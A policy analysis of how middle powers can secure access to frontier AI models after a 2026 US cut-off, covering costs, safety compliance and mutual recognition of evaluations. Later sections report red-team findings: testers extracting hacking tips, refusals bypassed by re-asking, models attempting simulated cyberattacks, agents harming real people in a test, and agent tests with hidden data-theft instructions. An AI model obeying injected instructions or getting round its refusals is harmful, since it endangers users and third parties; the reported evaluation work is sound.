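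The political reaction was stronger than the practical loss. G7 leaders discussed a "trusted partner" scheme for access to the most advanced models, according to the Grenada Chronicle. Fortune (2026) reported that Sergey Lagodinsky, a German member of the European Parliament, wanted the EU to pool computing power with Canada, Australia, Singapore and the UK.

In *Sovereign by necessity?*, published in August, Alan Woodward and Andrew Rogoyski of the University of Surrey conclude that a government can, within days, withdraw a model sold as an online service, even from allies and without published criteria. They compare this with GPS. The United States deliberately degraded the civilian signal until 2000 and afterwards kept the ability to deny it in a crisis. Europe built its own satellite navigation system, Galileo, despite decades of alliance with Washington.

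Woodward and Rogoyski do not recommend a Galileo for AI, however, because they expect the gap to the frontier to widen. They think countries with little AI capability need assured access to good enough models, a fallback if that access fails, and people who can test and run whatever models they obtain.

The June cut-off could be seen as an aberration, since the administration said at the time that it wanted the model back on sale as soon as possible, and the model did return. But Woodward and Rogoyski argue that governments tend to reuse a tool once they have shown that it works, and that other developers have since accepted a government say in who may use their most advanced systems. One event can't show how often cut-offs will happen, but it is enough to make them a normal planning risk.

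### Buying from abroad

Buying costs the least and gives a country the best models straight away, but it requires good contracts, staff who can judge the products, and alternatives if a supplier fails.

*Import Imperatives*, which Leicht wrote before the cut-off, distinguishes three dangers for a buyer. A supplier might raise prices or reduce quality, as software companies often do, so buyers need systems that can switch between models. A supplier might also ration access when computing power is short, a risk a buyer can reduce by using data centres in several countries, including its own. The worst case is a complete cut-off, a risk Leicht thought no country could avoid entirely at a reasonable price. He suggested secure domestic data centres for national security work, and a developer such as Mistral that European allies could share as a fallback.

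Ordinary subscriptions give a country little say over price, data or continued service. Leicht proposes that governments negotiate these terms in framework agreements with developers, covering both public services and private firms.

Three of Chatham House's four approaches are ways of buying on better terms:

- **Specialise.** A country makes something the AI industry can't do without, as the Netherlands does with ASML's machines, and trades it for long-term access. It also needs the power to block foreign takeovers of such companies.
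- **Align.** The country commits to one superpower in return for preferential treatment, as the UAE has done, and writes down when the superpower may suspend access.
- **Hedge.** Like Japan, the country combines several suppliers with some domestic models. It requires them to be interchangeable, and sets aside money and agrees on substitutes in advance.

A buyer's own safety rules can delay or deter a foreign release. The supplier's government can also impose safety rules that affect the buyer, as it did with the June order. Talks between an American company and the American government led to the new filter on Fable 5, which changed what programmers in Seoul or Berlin could do with the model.

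This is the main weakness of buying, because no contract with a company can stop its government from issuing an order. Woodward and Rogoyski therefore want governments to negotiate directly for published criteria, advance consultation, remedies and exemptions for allies. A supplier's interest in foreign revenue offers some protection, but it did not prevent the June order.

They also advise using at least two suppliers, preferably from different producing countries. In practice that means one American and one Chinese supplier, but Features and Targets argues that middle powers can't rely on Chinese models for the work where access matters most. A hidden backdoor in the weights would be hard to detect. A government could still use Chinese models for routine work and keep them out of defence.

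### Following behind the frontier

A country that follows behind accepts a model some months old in exchange for control over it. The country can run open-weight models that others have published, or support a domestic developer that trains its own.

Running models that others have built is cheap by the standards of this industry. Woodward and Rogoyski estimate that a domestic computing site for government and critical services costs tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language or a particular field costs single-digit millions, and a testing and training programme costs tens of millions a year.

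The computing site matters as much as the weights. Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run one installation of Kimi K3, so a ministry that stored the weights but had nowhere to run them would have no working fallback. A country also has to rehearse switching models, because software built around one model often fails with another.

Nobody can recall weights that a country has already stored, and suppliers have noticed that this is appealing. Lawfare reports that the Chinese developer Z.ai released an open model the day after the June order and advertised it as free of borders. A few days later Sakana, a Japanese company, promised frontier capability "without the risk of export controls".

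#### How safety rules affect open weights

A country can keep using open weights it has already downloaded, but it can't be sure that the next model's weights will be published. Some developers stop publishing weights for safety reasons. Features and Targets reports that Meta withheld the weights of Muse Spark partly because the model had crossed the company's own safety thresholds. Abecassis and colleagues expect security agencies to press developers to withhold weights once open models reach dangerous levels of ability. The Chinese company Alibaba also kept the weights of two recent Qwen versions private, and China's government could restrict exports.

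In July 2026 there were reports that the United States might restrict Chinese open-weight models. A group representing 179 technology founders and companies objected, as did a coalition including Microsoft, Nvidia, Meta and Mistral. The coalition argued that defenders need models as capable as the attackers'. OpenAI and Anthropic argued the other side in Washington. If a country counted on Chinese weights as a backup for American models, the United States could therefore restrict its access to both.

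A domestic follower that trains above the EU's compute threshold has all the systemic-risk duties, even if it gives its model away. A government that only hosts a foreign model avoids most of the developer's costs but must do more of its own testing, especially if the developer has not signed the EU's Code.

#### The argument about fallback models

Features and Targets makes the best case for a domestic follower. Access to American models can become conditional, and other countries may stop releasing open models. A state-backed laboratory could therefore build models that improve on the best open ones without trying to match the best closed ones. The national security services and domestic companies would adapt them for their own use. Having these models to fall back on would also strengthen a country's position in negotiations with American suppliers, since they would have less to threaten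 it with.

This case has a weakness. Features and Targets says that middle powers need frontier AI in fields where small differences in ability are decisive, such as defence. A model that trails the frontier is least useful in those fields.

After the June cut-off, Leicht's *The Moonshot* argued more directly against building a follower. If the United States restricts access to its best models, he argues, a follower can't learn from systems it can't see or use, and falls further behind. If access stays open, the country would do better to import models. He concludes that a large project to build a follower addresses the wrong problem in both cases.

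The argument assumes that access is either permanently cut off or safely open, but in June 2026 it was neither. A model a few months old is most useful during a temporary or partial cut-off, because it lets hospitals and ministries keep working until access returns. Leicht does accept some benefits, such as secure models for work that doesn't need a frontier model, and supports encouraging followers through ordinary economic policy.

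### Building alone

A country that builds alone needs everything on the earlier list of a frontier developer's requirements, from chips to customers. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* (Abecassis and colleagues, November 2025) extends past trends to project that the leading training run would cost $1.1 billion in 2026 and $6.6 billion in 2028. The leading computing cluster would cost $5.7 billion in 2026 and $20.6 billion in 2028. A developer needs several training runs a year, so the cost of one run is not an annual budget.

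A successful national developer would protect its country from losing access to foreign models, but not to foreign chips, which are mostly American. It would also bear every safety duty alone, though the cost would be minor unless its government required the highest level of security.

A slow failure is more likely. In *Import Imperatives*, Leicht warns that a government that has put a few hundred million dollars into a national developer will find it hard to admit that it has lost the money. It may wait another year, or force its hospitals and companies to use an inferior product to keep the developer in business. He suggests giving limited support, for as long as it pays its way, without favouring the national company over imports.

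Some favour starting nationally because one government can act sooner than ten. Features and Targets proposes separate, informally linked national laboratories that could merge later. This would at least give each country something to bring to a joint project.

A national project can also aim at something narrower than the frontier. Japan's Noetra initiative, which has 44 investors, is developing models for robots and factories, and Brookings expects them to benefit from Japanese firms' data on how machines behave. Its planned site would have about 27,500 of Nvidia's Rubin chips. Its main general model is due around fiscal year 2028 and its robotics model around 2030, so neither would protect against a cut-off next year.

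### Building jointly

A joint project spreads the cost of training one model over many users. Abecassis and colleagues compare it with importing closed models, adopting open ones and supporting national champions. They conclude that only a partnership can reach the frontier at an affordable price and keep its members independent. Their ratings of the options are their own judgements, and the one for recruitment is open to question. The partnership would have a large pool to recruit from, since 87 of the 100 most-cited machine learning researchers come from, or work in, countries other than the United States and China. But that count includes people who may not want to move, such as a French researcher who has spent ten years at a Californian company.

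The proposed partnership would have a few main sites, and members could contribute money, computing power, data or staff. Each member would get rights to use the models, possibly in proportion to what it puts in. Appointed leaders would run the project without asking every government's permission.

Building jointly makes safety compliance easier to afford because most of it is a fixed cost. Five national programmes that each spent 5.5 million euros a year on staff, testing and security would spend 27.5 million in total, while one joint developer might spend little more than 5.5 million. The saving is tiny compared with the cost of chips, but joint development also frees skilled testers, who are scarce. At the highest security level, sharing the cost could decide whether a project is possible. A secure site costing $10 billion would take up 2 per cent of a $500 billion project's budget, but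 would cost twice as much as a country with $5 billion could spend.

#### Leicht's $500 billion project

Leicht's estimate is the most detailed public one, though he calls it an informed guess. The items he lists add up to between $486 billion and $511 billion.

| Item | Cost over four years |
|---|---|
| 3 million Blackwell-class chips in data centres using 5 to 6 gigawatts | $275–300 billion |
| Measures to keep public support, such as lower electricity bills and payments to host regions | $80 billion |
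| About 3,200 staff, including compensation for shares they give up | $65 billion |
| Computing power to use until the data centres open | $25 billion |
| Buying roughly half of the middle powers' existing AI companies | $25 billion |
| Electricity and grid improvements | $13 billion |
| Foreign AI coding agents for the first 18 months | $3 billion |

If the EU paid the full $125 billion a year, it would spend about 0.7 per cent of its GDP. Leicht's core members are the EU, Canada and Australia. He would invite Britain, Japan and South Korea but doubts they would reliably join, because they depend on American security guarantees. Members would have to commit most of their money irrevocably, since the United States would try to buy off individual countries.

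Even this may be too little. Under earlier forecasts, OpenAI and Anthropic would each have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, as much as Leicht's project would have after four years. Leicht answers that the project would serve few customers at first and could use more of its chips for research. That helps, but the leaders will probably keep expanding. In a podcast interview with Tom Reed, recorded on 19 June, Leicht estimated that each six months of delay would add about $100 billion to the cost.

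#### How joint projects fail

Brookings compares Airbus, the European aircraft maker, with Gaia-X, a European plan for shared cloud infrastructure. Airbus had a company responsible for delivery, its own balance sheet, and customers with binding orders. Gaia-X had a standards association, little capital, and no product that any one party had to deliver. It never produced a competitor to the American cloud companies.

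Brookings would tie access to contributions and let a supermajority approve large decisions, so that no single member could block them. It also suggests that public bodies promise to buy from the project, which would help it borrow. EU public bodies buy about 2 trillion euros of goods and services a year.

The project would still need American chips. Brookings expects the United States to respond with conditions on chip exports, stricter cloud contracts or pressure through security relationships. In August, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter to countries that had signed an American statement on AI. The draft described membership in Pax Silica, the American supply-chain partnership, as incompatible with "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". It is unclear whether the department sent the letter, but this wording could apply to a joint European and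 Asian developer as easily as to a Chinese organisation.

### Where the proposals conflict

The widest disagreement is over the value of partial success. Abecassis and colleagues say that a partnership would leave behind useful researchers, data and infrastructure even if it missed the frontier. Leicht says that a government should pay for the whole effort or not start, because a second-rate model would not protect it from the danger that justified the cost. Partial success is useful to a government that fears an 18-day outage, but it may not be to one that fears models with decisive military value will be locked up permanently.

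Their cost estimates also look incompatible. Abecassis and colleagues think Europe's existing and planned computing sites, worth more than 20 billion euros, could support frontier development for a few years, though keeping up would probably take much more. Leicht wants well over ten times the value of those sites for chips and data centres alone. The estimates differ partly because the Blueprint covers single training runs and clusters, while Leicht covers a whole company's costs over four years. The Blueprint also relied on five large sites being ready in 2027, but the EU opened its tender for them only in July 2026, and Brookings expects the first to start operating around mid-2028.

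Brookings also calls for several hundred billion dollars, but to put AI into factories, hospitals and power grids. It sees little point in building another general-purpose model when Chinese ones are nearly free. It admits the most plausible public funds amount to only tens of billions.

Leicht and Brookings also disagree on how to handle American pressure. Leicht would threaten to withhold ASML's machines, raw materials and perhaps memory chips if the United States stopped selling processors to the project. He expects Nvidia, which needs those supplies, to lobby on the project's behalf. Brookings warns that treating supplies as weapons would provoke the confrontation that middle powers want to avoid.

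Leicht has become more open to middle powers building their own models. In *Import Imperatives* he called this a core mistake, and treated a complete cut-off as an unlikely "nuclear option" because it would ruin the exporter's reputation. The June order came anyway, for domestic reasons unrelated to allies. In *The Moonshot* he wrote that sceptics like him had dismissed a sovereign frontier project too readily, and that it might yet become the only option.

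His recommendation changed much less. A few days later he told Reed that he still preferred to integrate with the American supply chain and that the joint project probably wouldn't happen. *The Moonshot* therefore sets out what real independence would cost if the import strategy failed, and an adviser shouldn't cite it as a recommendation to spend $500 billion now.

### A country with five billion dollars

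Suppose a government has $5 billion to spend over five years and has stated how much loss of foreign access it can tolerate. Hospitals, the power grid, the tax office and national cyber defence must not go without a working AI model for more than a day. Their fallback model can be up to six months behind the frontier. Everyone else can manage without the best foreign models for three weeks, slightly longer than they did in June 2026.

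If the country builds alone, its government spends $4 billion on computing over five years, or $800 million a year. At Epoch AI's figure of $8.5 million per megawatt per year, that pays for 94 megawatts, enough for about 45,000 Blackwell chips. Those chips equal about 114,000 H100s, less than a fifth of what SpaceXAI was using at the end of 2025. The whole five-year budget is smaller than the projected cost of one leading training run in 2028. The country could train a respectable model, but it would probably be more than six months behind the frontier.

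A country that put $5 billion into a joint project like Leicht's would provide 1 per cent of the money, so it would have little influence and would depend on others for the rest. Ten such countries could raise $50 billion, or $10 billion a year for five years. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing in the third quarter of 2026 alone.

Following behind might cost about $1.4 billion over five years. A 10-megawatt domestic site costs $85 million a year, or $425 million over the period, and holds about 4,800 chips, enough for at most 74 installations of Kimi K3. A testing team at $30 million a year adds $150 million. A domestic developer of Mistral's size might need $170 million a year, or $850 million over the period. Its annual budget would include $120 million for research computing, $45 million for 300 staff and $5.5 million for safety compliance.

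**Buying.** Assume $100 million a year for the public sector's use of foreign models, plus the same testing team. The total is $650 million.

| Route | Spending | When protection begins | A working model within a day of a cut-off? | Fallback within six months of the frontier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alone | $5 billion | After a year or more | Yes, once the model is ready | Unlikely |
| Jointly | $5 billion | Probably after two years or more | Yes, if partners keep their promises | Possibly |
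| Following | $1.4 billion | When the site opens | Yes | Probably for general work, doubtful for cyber defence |
| Buying | $650 million | Never, without a fallback | Not if the order covers all its suppliers | No fallback |

No single route meets the government's conditions, but a combination comes close. The government could buy the best foreign models for daily use and keep open-weight models running at home for essential services. This costs about $1.1 billion without a domestic developer. The combination is weakest in cyber defence, where open-weight models were six to seven months behind in October. The government would have to negotiate an exemption for its cyber defenders, which deserves more diplomatic effort than seeking general promises of access.

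A domestic developer is worth adding if the government expects others to stop publishing weights. Sharing the developer among five allies would cut each country's annual cost from $170 million to $34 million, and its safety compliance cost from $5.5 million to $1.1 million.

At least $3 billion would remain. The government could offer part of it to a joint project, payable only if enough other countries sign binding commitments by a fixed date. Woodward and Rogoyski would put money into basic cybersecurity first, since most attacks still exploit simple weaknesses such as unpatched software.

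The government can check whether the domestic site is worth its price. For example, if a complete loss of AI would cost essential services $50 million a day and the site would halve that damage as a fallback, it would save $450 million in an 18-day cut-off. At $85 million a year, the site would be worth its price if such cut-offs happened more than about once every five years. The June order would not have counted as one, because Anthropic's older models stayed available.

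The choice depends on how much loss of foreign AI the government can tolerate. If every service could manage without foreign AI for three weeks, two suppliers and a testing team would be enough, and most of the $5 billion could be spent elsewhere. If the government could not accept any loss of frontier capability, $5 billion would not be enough. The government would need a joint project on Leicht's scale, which would still depend on American chips.

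## Lowering the cost for new developers without lowering the standard

A domestic developer has to pay for safety compliance whether its government builds alone, joins a shared project or supports a follower. In the earlier example, safety duties added about 4.15 million euros a year to the small developer's costs. A government with binding rules can relax them for some developers. Most middle powers have no such rules, but any government can pay for part of the testing or security.

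### Revenue cut-offs

California and New York excuse frontier developers with revenue of $500 million or less from writing and publishing a risk framework. A cut-off like this is easy to check against a company's accounts, and it helps the companies most burdened by fixed costs.

A company that reaches $500 million in revenue takes on all the extra duties at once, but this is a small problem. If the duties cost $3 million a year, they would take 0.6 per cent of that revenue, and few companies would stop growing to avoid that. A bigger problem is that revenue is a poor guide to what a model can do, especially when the developer is state-funded and has few customers.

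The EU uses company size more narrowly. Small and mid-sized companies still have to run the tests, but the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* lets them put less detail in their Model Reports, have one board member oversee risk instead of a committee, and ask the AI Office for help with outside evaluation.

### Duties that grow with capability

Rules can also start light and become stricter as a model's abilities increase. The Code partly does this, since tests are lighter during development than before release and developers can add security in stages. Once the full security duty applies, the company must plan for insiders and for outside attackers equivalent to about ten experienced professionals with several months and up to 1 million euros to spend.

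Someone has to measure a model's abilities before anyone knows which duties apply, but AISI warned in July that low-budget tests can understate those abilities, according to MLex's *AI cyber risks may be understated by lower-budget tests, UK institute warns* (2026).

According to NIST, Kimi K3 completed a simulated 32-step attack on a company network in one of ten attempts during a joint British and American test. If its true success rate is 10 per cent, a tester who ran the attack once would have had a 90 per cent chance of seeing it fail, and a tester who ran it five times would still have had a 59 per cent chance of seeing only failures. A law that ties duties to capability therefore needs a minimum standard for the first test, which limits the savings. Better software can reduce the cost a little. AISI has published a free tool that stops a test once the estimate is precise enough.

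### Free testing by a state institute

Britain's AISI is the best-known example of a government testing models at its own expense. It tests models before release and tries to break through their safeguards. Its staff got OpenAI's newest chatbot to give hacking tips after about six hours, according to The New York Times' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026). AISI reports such weaknesses to the company, which tries to fix them and reports back. The institute also tests the monitors that companies use to watch their own models, and it publishes its testing software. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 advanced models.

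In May 2026 the institute had about 100 staff and £360 million of government backing. The Treasury added £120 million in October (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI*, 2026). Both sums appear to cover several years, so neither is the annual cost. Pay is probably a small part of that cost. Staff below senior level earn at most £145,000, and 100 people at that rate would cost £14.5 million a year. The American equivalent will receive only about $10 million this year.

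Free testing rarely goes to newcomers. In its first year AISI concentrated on models likely to match or surpass the best available, so its free testing went to the companies most able to pay for their own. A middle power that wanted to help a domestic developer behind the frontier would have to reserve testing places for it.

A long wait could also cost the developer more than the free tests save. The Code suggests that an evaluation team needs at least 20 business days, or about four weeks, for most tests. The small developer loses 82,000 euros for each day of delay, so four weeks would cost it about 2.3 million euros if none of the testing overlapped with other work. Its whole testing budget was 1 million euros, so an institute that added 13 days to the wait would cost the developer more than the free tests saved.

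Voluntary testing has gaps too. AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe* cites a September Financial Times report that Anthropic had withheld its latest model from AISI. OpenAI had let the institute test GPT-6 Astra before release a week earlier.

Buyers may also mistake a test for official approval. The British MP Anneliese Dodds pointed out in Parliament that AISI's pre-release work did not stop the chatbot Grok from producing over 3 million sexualised images, according to Westminster Brief. AISI concentrates on cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons, and manipulation, so a good result on its tests is weak evidence that a model is safe from other harms.

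Testing can itself cause incidents. AISI began adding live monitoring and tighter limits on internet access after AI agents acted against real people during a cyber test in July (*Incident Report*, 2026). A new institute should budget for both from the start.

### Shared secure data centres

Security was the small developer's largest cost, at 3 million euros a year. A government could build one secure site where several developers train and store their models. The site's operator could control who enters the building, keep the weights encrypted, and watch for intruders at all hours. Each developer would still have to check its own staff's backgrounds, limit how many of them can access the weights, and review the software that handles the weights.

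Suppose five developers each employ 15 security staff, 75 people in total. If a shared site handled a third of each team's work with 10 staff of its own, the total would fall to 60. At 150,000 euros a person, that saves 2.25 million euros a year, or 450,000 for each developer. The saving would be far larger at the highest security level.

A shared site also has new weaknesses. One break-in or one dishonest employee of the operator could expose five companies' models. The contract has to specify who is responsible for a leak, because otherwise each developer may assume that the operator is handling a problem that only the developer can see.

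### Reusing an earlier evaluation

Under the Code, a developer can do less work on a new model if it is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed. The developer compares the two models separately for each risk, so the new model might qualify on manipulation but not on cyberattacks.

The older model, called the safe reference model, must meet three conditions:

- It was on the market before the Code came out in July 2025, or its developer has completed a full assessment, found the risks acceptable and given the AI Office a Model Report.
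- The company making the comparison knows enough about its design, abilities and safeguards. The Code presumes this for the company's own models. It also presumes it for another company's model if the company has everything it would need to assess that model itself, including the weights.
- There are no other good reasons to think its risks are unacceptable.

The company then has to show that the new model creates no materially different route to harm. The new model must score no higher than the reference on quick tests of general and dangerous abilities, apart from small increases that add no real risk. It must also have no known difference from the reference, such as weaker safeguards, that would make it materially more dangerous. The company has to leave a margin for uncertainty in all of this.

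If the new model qualifies, the company does not need an outside evaluation before release. It also does not have to give outside evaluators free access afterwards or publish a summary of its Model Report. If the model qualifies on every risk, the company can skip the six-monthly update too. The company must still identify the risks, run the quick tests and justify to the AI Office its comparison with the reference model. If the reference model later loses its status, the company has six months to find another or do the work it skipped.

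The talk *The EU Code of Practice* gives the example of a company that trains Opus, Sonnet and Haiku, Anthropic's large, medium and small models, at the same time. If the company shows that Opus is safe and gives Sonnet and Haiku similar protections, it has little extra to do for the two smaller models.

A newcomer gains much less from this provision, which mostly helps companies that already sell several models. It has no assessed model of its own, and the weights of leading American models are secret. It could download Kimi K3.1 Pro, but that model came out after the Code, and its developer has not signed up to the Code's assessments. Mistral can use models it released before July 2025 as references, but Mistral Large 4 almost certainly scores higher. A newcomer would start to benefit when it released a smaller version or minor update of its first assessed model.

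A state institute could make the provision more useful to newcomers. If a leading developer agreed, the institute could keep the reference model's test results confidential and run the same tests on the newcomer's model. The newcomer would learn only whether it qualified.

The quick tests are the weak point, for the reasons AISI gave about cheap testing. Small increases could also add up. If each model could score 2 per cent above its reference and then become the next reference, the tenth model could score 22 per cent above the original. The Code seems to prevent this, because a reference released after July 2025 needs a full assessment, and a model that relied on the shortcut has not had one.

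#### The security exemption

The Code also exempts a model from its security duties if it is less capable than at least one open-weight model. A thief would gain little from stealing a model when a better one is free to download. A newcomer can use this exemption immediately. It could save the small developer 1 million of the 3 million euros, since the developer would have spent the other 2 million on security without the law.

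The Code does not specify how to decide whether one model is inferior to another. A model might score lower overall but know more about biology, which would give a thief a reason to steal it. The relief may also be temporary, because if the developer's next model overtakes the best open one, the developer needs proper security by the time it trains that model, and hiring and vetting staff takes months.

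### Whether a follower needs less scrutiny

A developer some months behind the frontier can argue that testers have already examined stronger models, so its own model adds little danger. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter partly agree. They think the systemic-risk duties should cover only risks specific to the most advanced abilities, and they want the Commission to say so in its enforcement priorities.

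But the earlier assessments did not find the stronger models safe to release without restrictions. Anthropic kept Mythos from the public in April because of its hacking abilities, and returned Fable 5 to sale in July only with a stricter filter. If a follower releases a model with the same abilities but without such restrictions, the earlier assessments are no evidence that the release is safe.

Followers' safeguards have been weaker in practice. Kimi K3's did not stop it from attempting cyberattacks in the British and American tests. NIST's testers turned off the American models' safeguards to measure their full abilities, but the public gets those models with safeguards on, so Kimi K3's lower score exaggerates how much safer it is in the hands of an ordinary attacker. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports that the Chinese model DeepSeek V4-Pro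 sometimes refused a task, but testers got past this by asking again.

Weaker models can also be much cheaper to use. AISI compared DeepSeek V4-Pro with Claude Opus 4.5 on cyber tasks that both solved every time. DeepSeek cost $0.28 a task and Opus $12.50, about 45 times as much. An attacker with little money could make many more attempts with the cheaper model.

Because a developer cannot monitor or ban users once it has released a model's weights, AISI calls the risk of misuse "persistent and irreversible". Removing dangerous material from the training data may help, because the model then never learns it. AISI found in October that this worked well for open-weight protein models, but that further training by users might undo it.

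The number of months behind is also a poor measure of danger, because the frontier moves unevenly. A model seven months behind Mythos would have reached its level of cyber ability in November. In a year of slow progress the same lag might mean very little danger, and after a sudden jump it could mean a great deal. (AISI cautions that open models may not repeat the jump that Mythos made.)

The follower's argument is much stronger if it compares the new model with models that anyone can already download. If the new model is weaker than an existing open-weight model in each dangerous field, and its safeguards are at least as good, releasing it gives attackers almost nothing new. A regulator could then drop the most expensive work, such as human uplift studies and outside evaluation. It should still require field-by-field tests of dangerous abilities, a test of the safeguards and incident reports,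 because nobody could check the comparison without them.

### A small firm with a frontier-level model

Supporters of small firms sometimes ask for a full exemption below a certain size, even for a highly capable model, rather than just lighter paperwork. They can argue that a small firm has few users and cannot spread its costs.

Some harms grow with the number of users. Bad medical advice or gradual manipulation does more damage when millions of people use a model, so a firm with few customers could reasonably do less monitoring after release. But one user may be enough to cause serious harm with a cyberattack or biological weapon, and if someone steals the weights or the firm publishes them, its number of customers no longer matters. Safety rules should therefore let a small firm do less of the work that depends on the number of users, but require the same tests, safeguards and security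 as for any other firm with an equally dangerous model.

Most small firms in this position could afford the added compliance, which costs only 3 to 8 per cent as much as the research computing for a model like Mistral Large 4. The cost could be a barrier for a firm that spends a few million dollars adapting someone else's open-weight model and makes it more dangerous in the process, because that firm might spend as much on compliance as on development.

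The government could pay new developers' compliance costs while keeping the safety requirements in place. Covering five small developers would cost about 21 million euros a year, less than South Korea spends on six months of chips for one of its national teams. The subsidy should pay for specific work, such as an outside evaluation, so that firms cannot spend it on something else.

### Judging a proposed relief

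An adviser can put three questions to any proposal to help new developers. Which cost does it remove? What risk does it leave? Who carries that risk? The answers for the measures above are:

| Relief | Cost it removes | Risk it leaves | Who carries the risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue cut-off | Frameworks and reports | A capable model from a firm with low revenue gets little oversight | The public |
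| Duties that grow with capability | Full testing of weak models | A cheap first test misses a dangerous ability | The public |
| Free state testing | Fees and computing for tests | Long waits; buyers mistake a test for approval | The developer and its customers |
| Shared data centre | Part of the security staff and buildings | One break-in exposes several models | Every developer on the site, and the public |
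| Reuse of an evaluation | Outside evaluation and some reports | Quick tests miss a difference from the reference model | Users and the public |
| Security exemption | Protection of the weights | A thief takes a model that is stronger in one field | The public |
| Subsidy for safety work | Any cost the government chooses | The firm fails anyway | Taxpayers |

Relief that leaves people in other countries with the risk of a cyberattack needs more justification than relief funded by taxpayers, who can at least vote out a government that wastes their money.

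One current proposal, which the talk attributes to the Code's drafters, is to raise the EU's compute threshold from 10^25 to 10^26 FLOP. This would save a developer of Mistral's size the full 4.15 million euros. It would also end the outside evaluation of models like Mistral Large 4, whose weights are already public and would stay public if someone later found a dangerous ability. The AI Office could still impose the duties on an individual model below the new threshold, but it would first have to learn that the model was dangerous, and the developer would usually no longer have to send it the test results.

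## Getting evaluations recognised in other countries

A government can ease a new developer's duties at home, but other governments can still require the same tests. A company in Seoul that sells one model in three markets could end up paying for three outside evaluations. Mutual recognition would let it pay for only one. How much control each government gives up depends on what it agrees to accept.

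### Test data, conclusions and certificates

A government can accept another country's test data, conclusions or certificates. For example, the data from the joint British and American tests of Kimi K3 included one success in ten attempts at a simulated attack on a company network. From this, the testers concluded that the model could attack small, weakly defended networks by itself if someone first gave it access. Neither government issued a certificate, which would have stated that the model was safe enough to sell.

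| What a country accepts | What it still decides for itself | What the countries need in common |
|---|---|---|
| Test data | What the results mean, and whether to allow the model | The same test methods, and honest and skilled testers |
| Conclusions | Whether to allow the model | The same methods, good testers and one way of interpreting results |
| Certificate | Almost nothing | All of the above, similar laws and a similar tolerance for risk |

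Countries have hardly any frontier model certificates to accept from one another, because even the EU doesn't approve models before release. A recognition agreement signed today could therefore cover only evaluation data and conclusions.

### What other industries have learned

Chemical regulators accept each other's safety data but make their own decisions. Since 1981 the members of the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, have had to accept data from one another's laboratories if the laboratories follow the OECD's test guidelines and its principles of good laboratory practice. The guidelines describe how to run each test, and the principles cover how a laboratory plans, records and archives its work. Brazil, India, South Africa and several other countries outside the OECD have joined the system.

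The OECD estimated in 2019 that its chemical safety programme saves governments and companies about 309 million euros a year, mainly because laboratories don't repeat tests. Each country still decides whether to allow a chemical.

The rules on laboratory practice came after American regulators discovered in the 1970s that Industrial Bio-Test, one of the country's largest toxicology laboratories, had fabricated results. Under the OECD system, national inspectors visit the laboratories, and teams from other countries check the inspectors.

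Makers of IT products such as firewalls can have one certificate accepted in about 30 countries. The certificates follow an international standard, the Common Criteria, which has seven assurance levels based on how deeply a laboratory has examined the product. Under an arrangement from 2000, member countries accepted each other's certificates up to level 4. In 2014 they lowered the general limit to level 2, and they accept deeper testing only for product types for which they have jointly written detailed requirements.

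The change reflects a problem that AI testers also face. Deeper tests depend more on the tester's judgement and are harder to compare with tests done elsewhere. A smaller group of European countries went on accepting each other's certificates up to level 4, and up to level 7 for smart cards and similar devices, which their laboratories knew well. An AI agreement could copy this pattern, with many countries accepting each other's results on simple standard tests and a few with the necessary expertise doing the same for difficult ones.

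Aviation shows what can happen when a trusted certifier makes a mistake. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the Boeing 737 MAX on 8 March 2017, and the EU's aviation agency, EASA, followed 19 days later. Two of the aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. Both times, flight-control software called MCAS had pushed the nose down because of a faulty sensor reading. A review by the FAA, NASA and nine foreign authorities found that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to independently assess Boeing's work on it.

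EASA then insisted on doing its own review of the redesigned aircraft, including test flights. It cleared the MAX to fly 70 days after the FAA did, with some extra conditions. EASA could do this because it still had engineers who knew how to assess an airliner. A country that relied on foreign AI tests and let its own testing team shrink could not do the same.

### What happened when institutes ran the same tests

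Ten governments and public bodies have been comparing their AI tests since November 2024 in what is now the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science. All the members except the United States are middle powers: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United Kingdom.

In the first exercise, testers from the United States, the United Kingdom and Singapore ran public tests on Llama-3.1 405B, an open-weight model from Meta. Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) gives these scores for two of them:

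| Test | Singapore | United Kingdom | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School maths problems (per cent correct) | 89.9, later corrected to 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading comprehension (F1 score, out of 100) | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

On the maths test, all three teams showed the model eight worked examples and asked it to reason step by step, but their first scores differed by up to 6.5 points. The teams exchanged code, read each other's transcripts, and found that their software extracted the final answer from the model's text in different ways and set different limits on the length of its reasoning. After they corrected these differences, the largest gap was 1.6 points.

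The teams' different prompting choices, rather than a bug, caused the gap on the reading test. The American team wrote detailed instructions and had the model reason before answering, while the British and Singaporean teams gave it basic instructions. The British and American scores were 9.4 points apart, far more than their margins of error of 0.4 and 0.3 points, which cover only chance variation within one set-up. If a law had placed extra duties on any model scoring above 80, only the American test would have triggered them.

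In its second exercise, in February 2025, the network used a common set-up for cybersecurity tests. The British institute ran them all on the French model Mistral Large with one software tool, Inspect, and other members analysed the results. According to the International Network of AI Safety Institutes (2025), agreeing on instructions and software in advance saved time and made the results easier to interpret.

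Grading was harder to standardise. The network also tested Mistral Large and Google's Gemma 2 in ten languages, using another AI model to grade the answers. The automated grades looked fairly consistent across languages, but native speakers found errors in them, especially in Telugu and Farsi. The human graders also disagreed with each other about some answers, even with a detailed guide.

#### The exercise on AI agents

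The third exercise, published in July 2025, tested AI agents. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how the testers defined a safe result. If a user asked for something harmful, such as finding a fake passport, the agent passed only by refusing. If the request was harmless but a file contained a hidden instruction to steal data, the agent had to ignore the instruction and still do the job. Refusing the whole task counted as a failure. A tester who counted that refusal as safe would have reported a higher pass rate for the same behaviour.

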